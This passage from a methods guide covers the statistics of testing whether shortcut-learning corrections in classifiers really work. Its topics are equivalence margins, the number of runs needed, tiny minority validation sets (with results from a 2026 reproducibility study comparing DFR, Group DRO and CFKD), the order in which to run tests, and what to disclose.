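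A margin chosen after seeing the data supports a weaker claim than one chosen beforehand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would satisfy and calls these margins exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are negligible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also reports the tightest margin that its data support. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivially small effect can be statistically significant, so the size of the bound is more informative than the significance test. For the invented case with 200 pairs, the bound could be stated as "the data rule out an effect of more than 7 points".

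#### Equivalence between the correction and the placebo

The claim "generic gain only" means that the description made no important difference, so it needs an equivalence test too. The number of runs matters most in this test. Knopov and Shvai revisited an experiment with two runs of each of two training methods, which differed by less than 0.006 in AUROC, a score that is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave a p-value of 0.33. Their simulations show that two runs per method would certify equivalence only about 3% of the time. Even if the methods were identical, each would need about 12 runs for an 80% chance of certifying equivalence.

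A standard approximation for identical methods, at the 5% level and with an 80% chance of success, is

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per method. With a standard deviation of 3 points between runs and a margin of 5 points, this gives about seven. The approximation is optimistic when $n$ is very small, and a pilot of two or three runs estimates $\sigma$ badly. Knopov and Shvai found that using an upper confidence bound on the pilot's variance made it much less likely that the main experiment would have too few runs.

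### When there are too few minority examples to tune on

The description-specific effect also depends on how researchers chose the settings of each run. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April 2026, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender tested what happens when examples that break the shortcut are scarce. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, only one class had this imbalance. Each minority group had 8 training and 2 validation images, while the test sets were much larger.

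They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each dataset version, then applied five corrections to it. They chose settings mostly by average group accuracy (the mean accuracy across the four groups) on the validation images. The table gives this accuracy on the test images for three of the corrections, with true group labels for methods that need them.

| Dataset and shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
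|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Blond hair, symmetric (sex) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Breast cancer tissue, asymmetric (hospital's color cast) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles, natural imbalance (follicle size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates edited images that change the model's answer. A teacher judges whether the true class changed too, and CFKD adds the images whose class did not change to the training data with their original label. CFKD had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions. But the teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a model trained on a balanced version of the data, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked.

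DFR had only 32 images to refit the last layer on most datasets. The model usually classified all of them correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and the weights hardly moved. The smallest group in the follicle data had 93 images, and DFR gained ten points there. A correction can therefore fail for lack of data, however good the description is.

With two validation images in a minority group, the group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points. A model that is right on 40% of such images gets both right 16% of the time. In a search over 20 settings that accurate, about three would score 100% on the group.

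Delzer and Bender saw this happen with P-ClArC, which removes the shortcut's direction from one layer of the network. On the asymmetric blond-hair data, validation accuracy was highest when they removed it after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when they removed it after the sixth. On the follicle data, which had more than two validation images per group, the selected model scored 76.6% on the test set, while another model that differed only in the method used to estimate the direction scored 81.1%. That 4.5-point difference is larger than some gains that papers attribute to a new method.

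Ordinary validation accuracy was no substitute. The uncorrected Squares model scored 97.5% on its validation images and 51.1%, about chance, on balanced test images.

The test results also warrant caution. In the worst group of the follicle data, DFR scored 70.8% and the four other corrections each scored 66.7%. These scores are consistent with a group of 24 images, of which DFR classified 17 correctly and the others 16. Delzer and Bender also trained only one uncorrected model per dataset version, so the ranking of methods could change with another starting model.

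If the validation set is this small, choosing the best setting for the correction and for the placebo makes both results depend partly on chance. Researchers can fix the settings in advance, or run the same grid for both and compare the average test results over the whole grid. If neither is possible, the accuracy part of the verdict is undecided, but a test on several hundred counterfactual pairs may still settle whether the model relies on the shortcut.

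### Which tests to run first

When time is short, the order should favor cheap tests that could overturn the claim:

1. Measure the ERM model's flip rate on held-out pairs and on placebo edits. If the two rates are about equal, there is little reliance to remove, and the remaining tests are probably unnecessary.
2. Run the placebo correction, ideally with several phrases. When the correction changes only the last layer, each run takes minutes.
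3. Measure flip rates for the corrected model and the placebo model on the same pairs.
4. Compare accuracy in all the groups, including the large ones. This needs no new model runs if the predictions are already on file.
5. Test one or two undescribed slices that someone chose without knowing the description.
6. Train the corrected model further, if anyone plans to do so after release.

Probes and erasure can wait, and a probe can't refute the correction anyway.

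Counterfactual pairs can be inexpensive, at least for text. Ravuru and Srivastava paid $6.89 to generate the edits for their language inference experiments and $0.23 to check them, and they reused the set for both models and every seed. Someone still has to audit a sample by hand.

### What to disclose

Readers can check the verdict only if the report includes:

- the exact description, the wordings that people tried and dropped, the threshold, and which images they looked at when writing it;
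- every placebo phrase and the result of each run, including the placebos that did well;
- the range of settings, the number of trials, the selection rule, and the number of validation examples in the smallest group;
- the number of seeds, with the result for each one;
- accuracy and the number of test examples for every group;
- the tool that made the test edits, whether the correction used the same tool, and the audited shares of edits that kept the label and that really changed the named feature;
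- flip rates on real and placebo edits for the ERM, placebo and corrected models;
- the equivalence margin, when the researchers fixed it, and the confidence interval;
- how they chose the undescribed slices, and how many they tested;
- each model's prediction for each test example, so that others can run paired tests.
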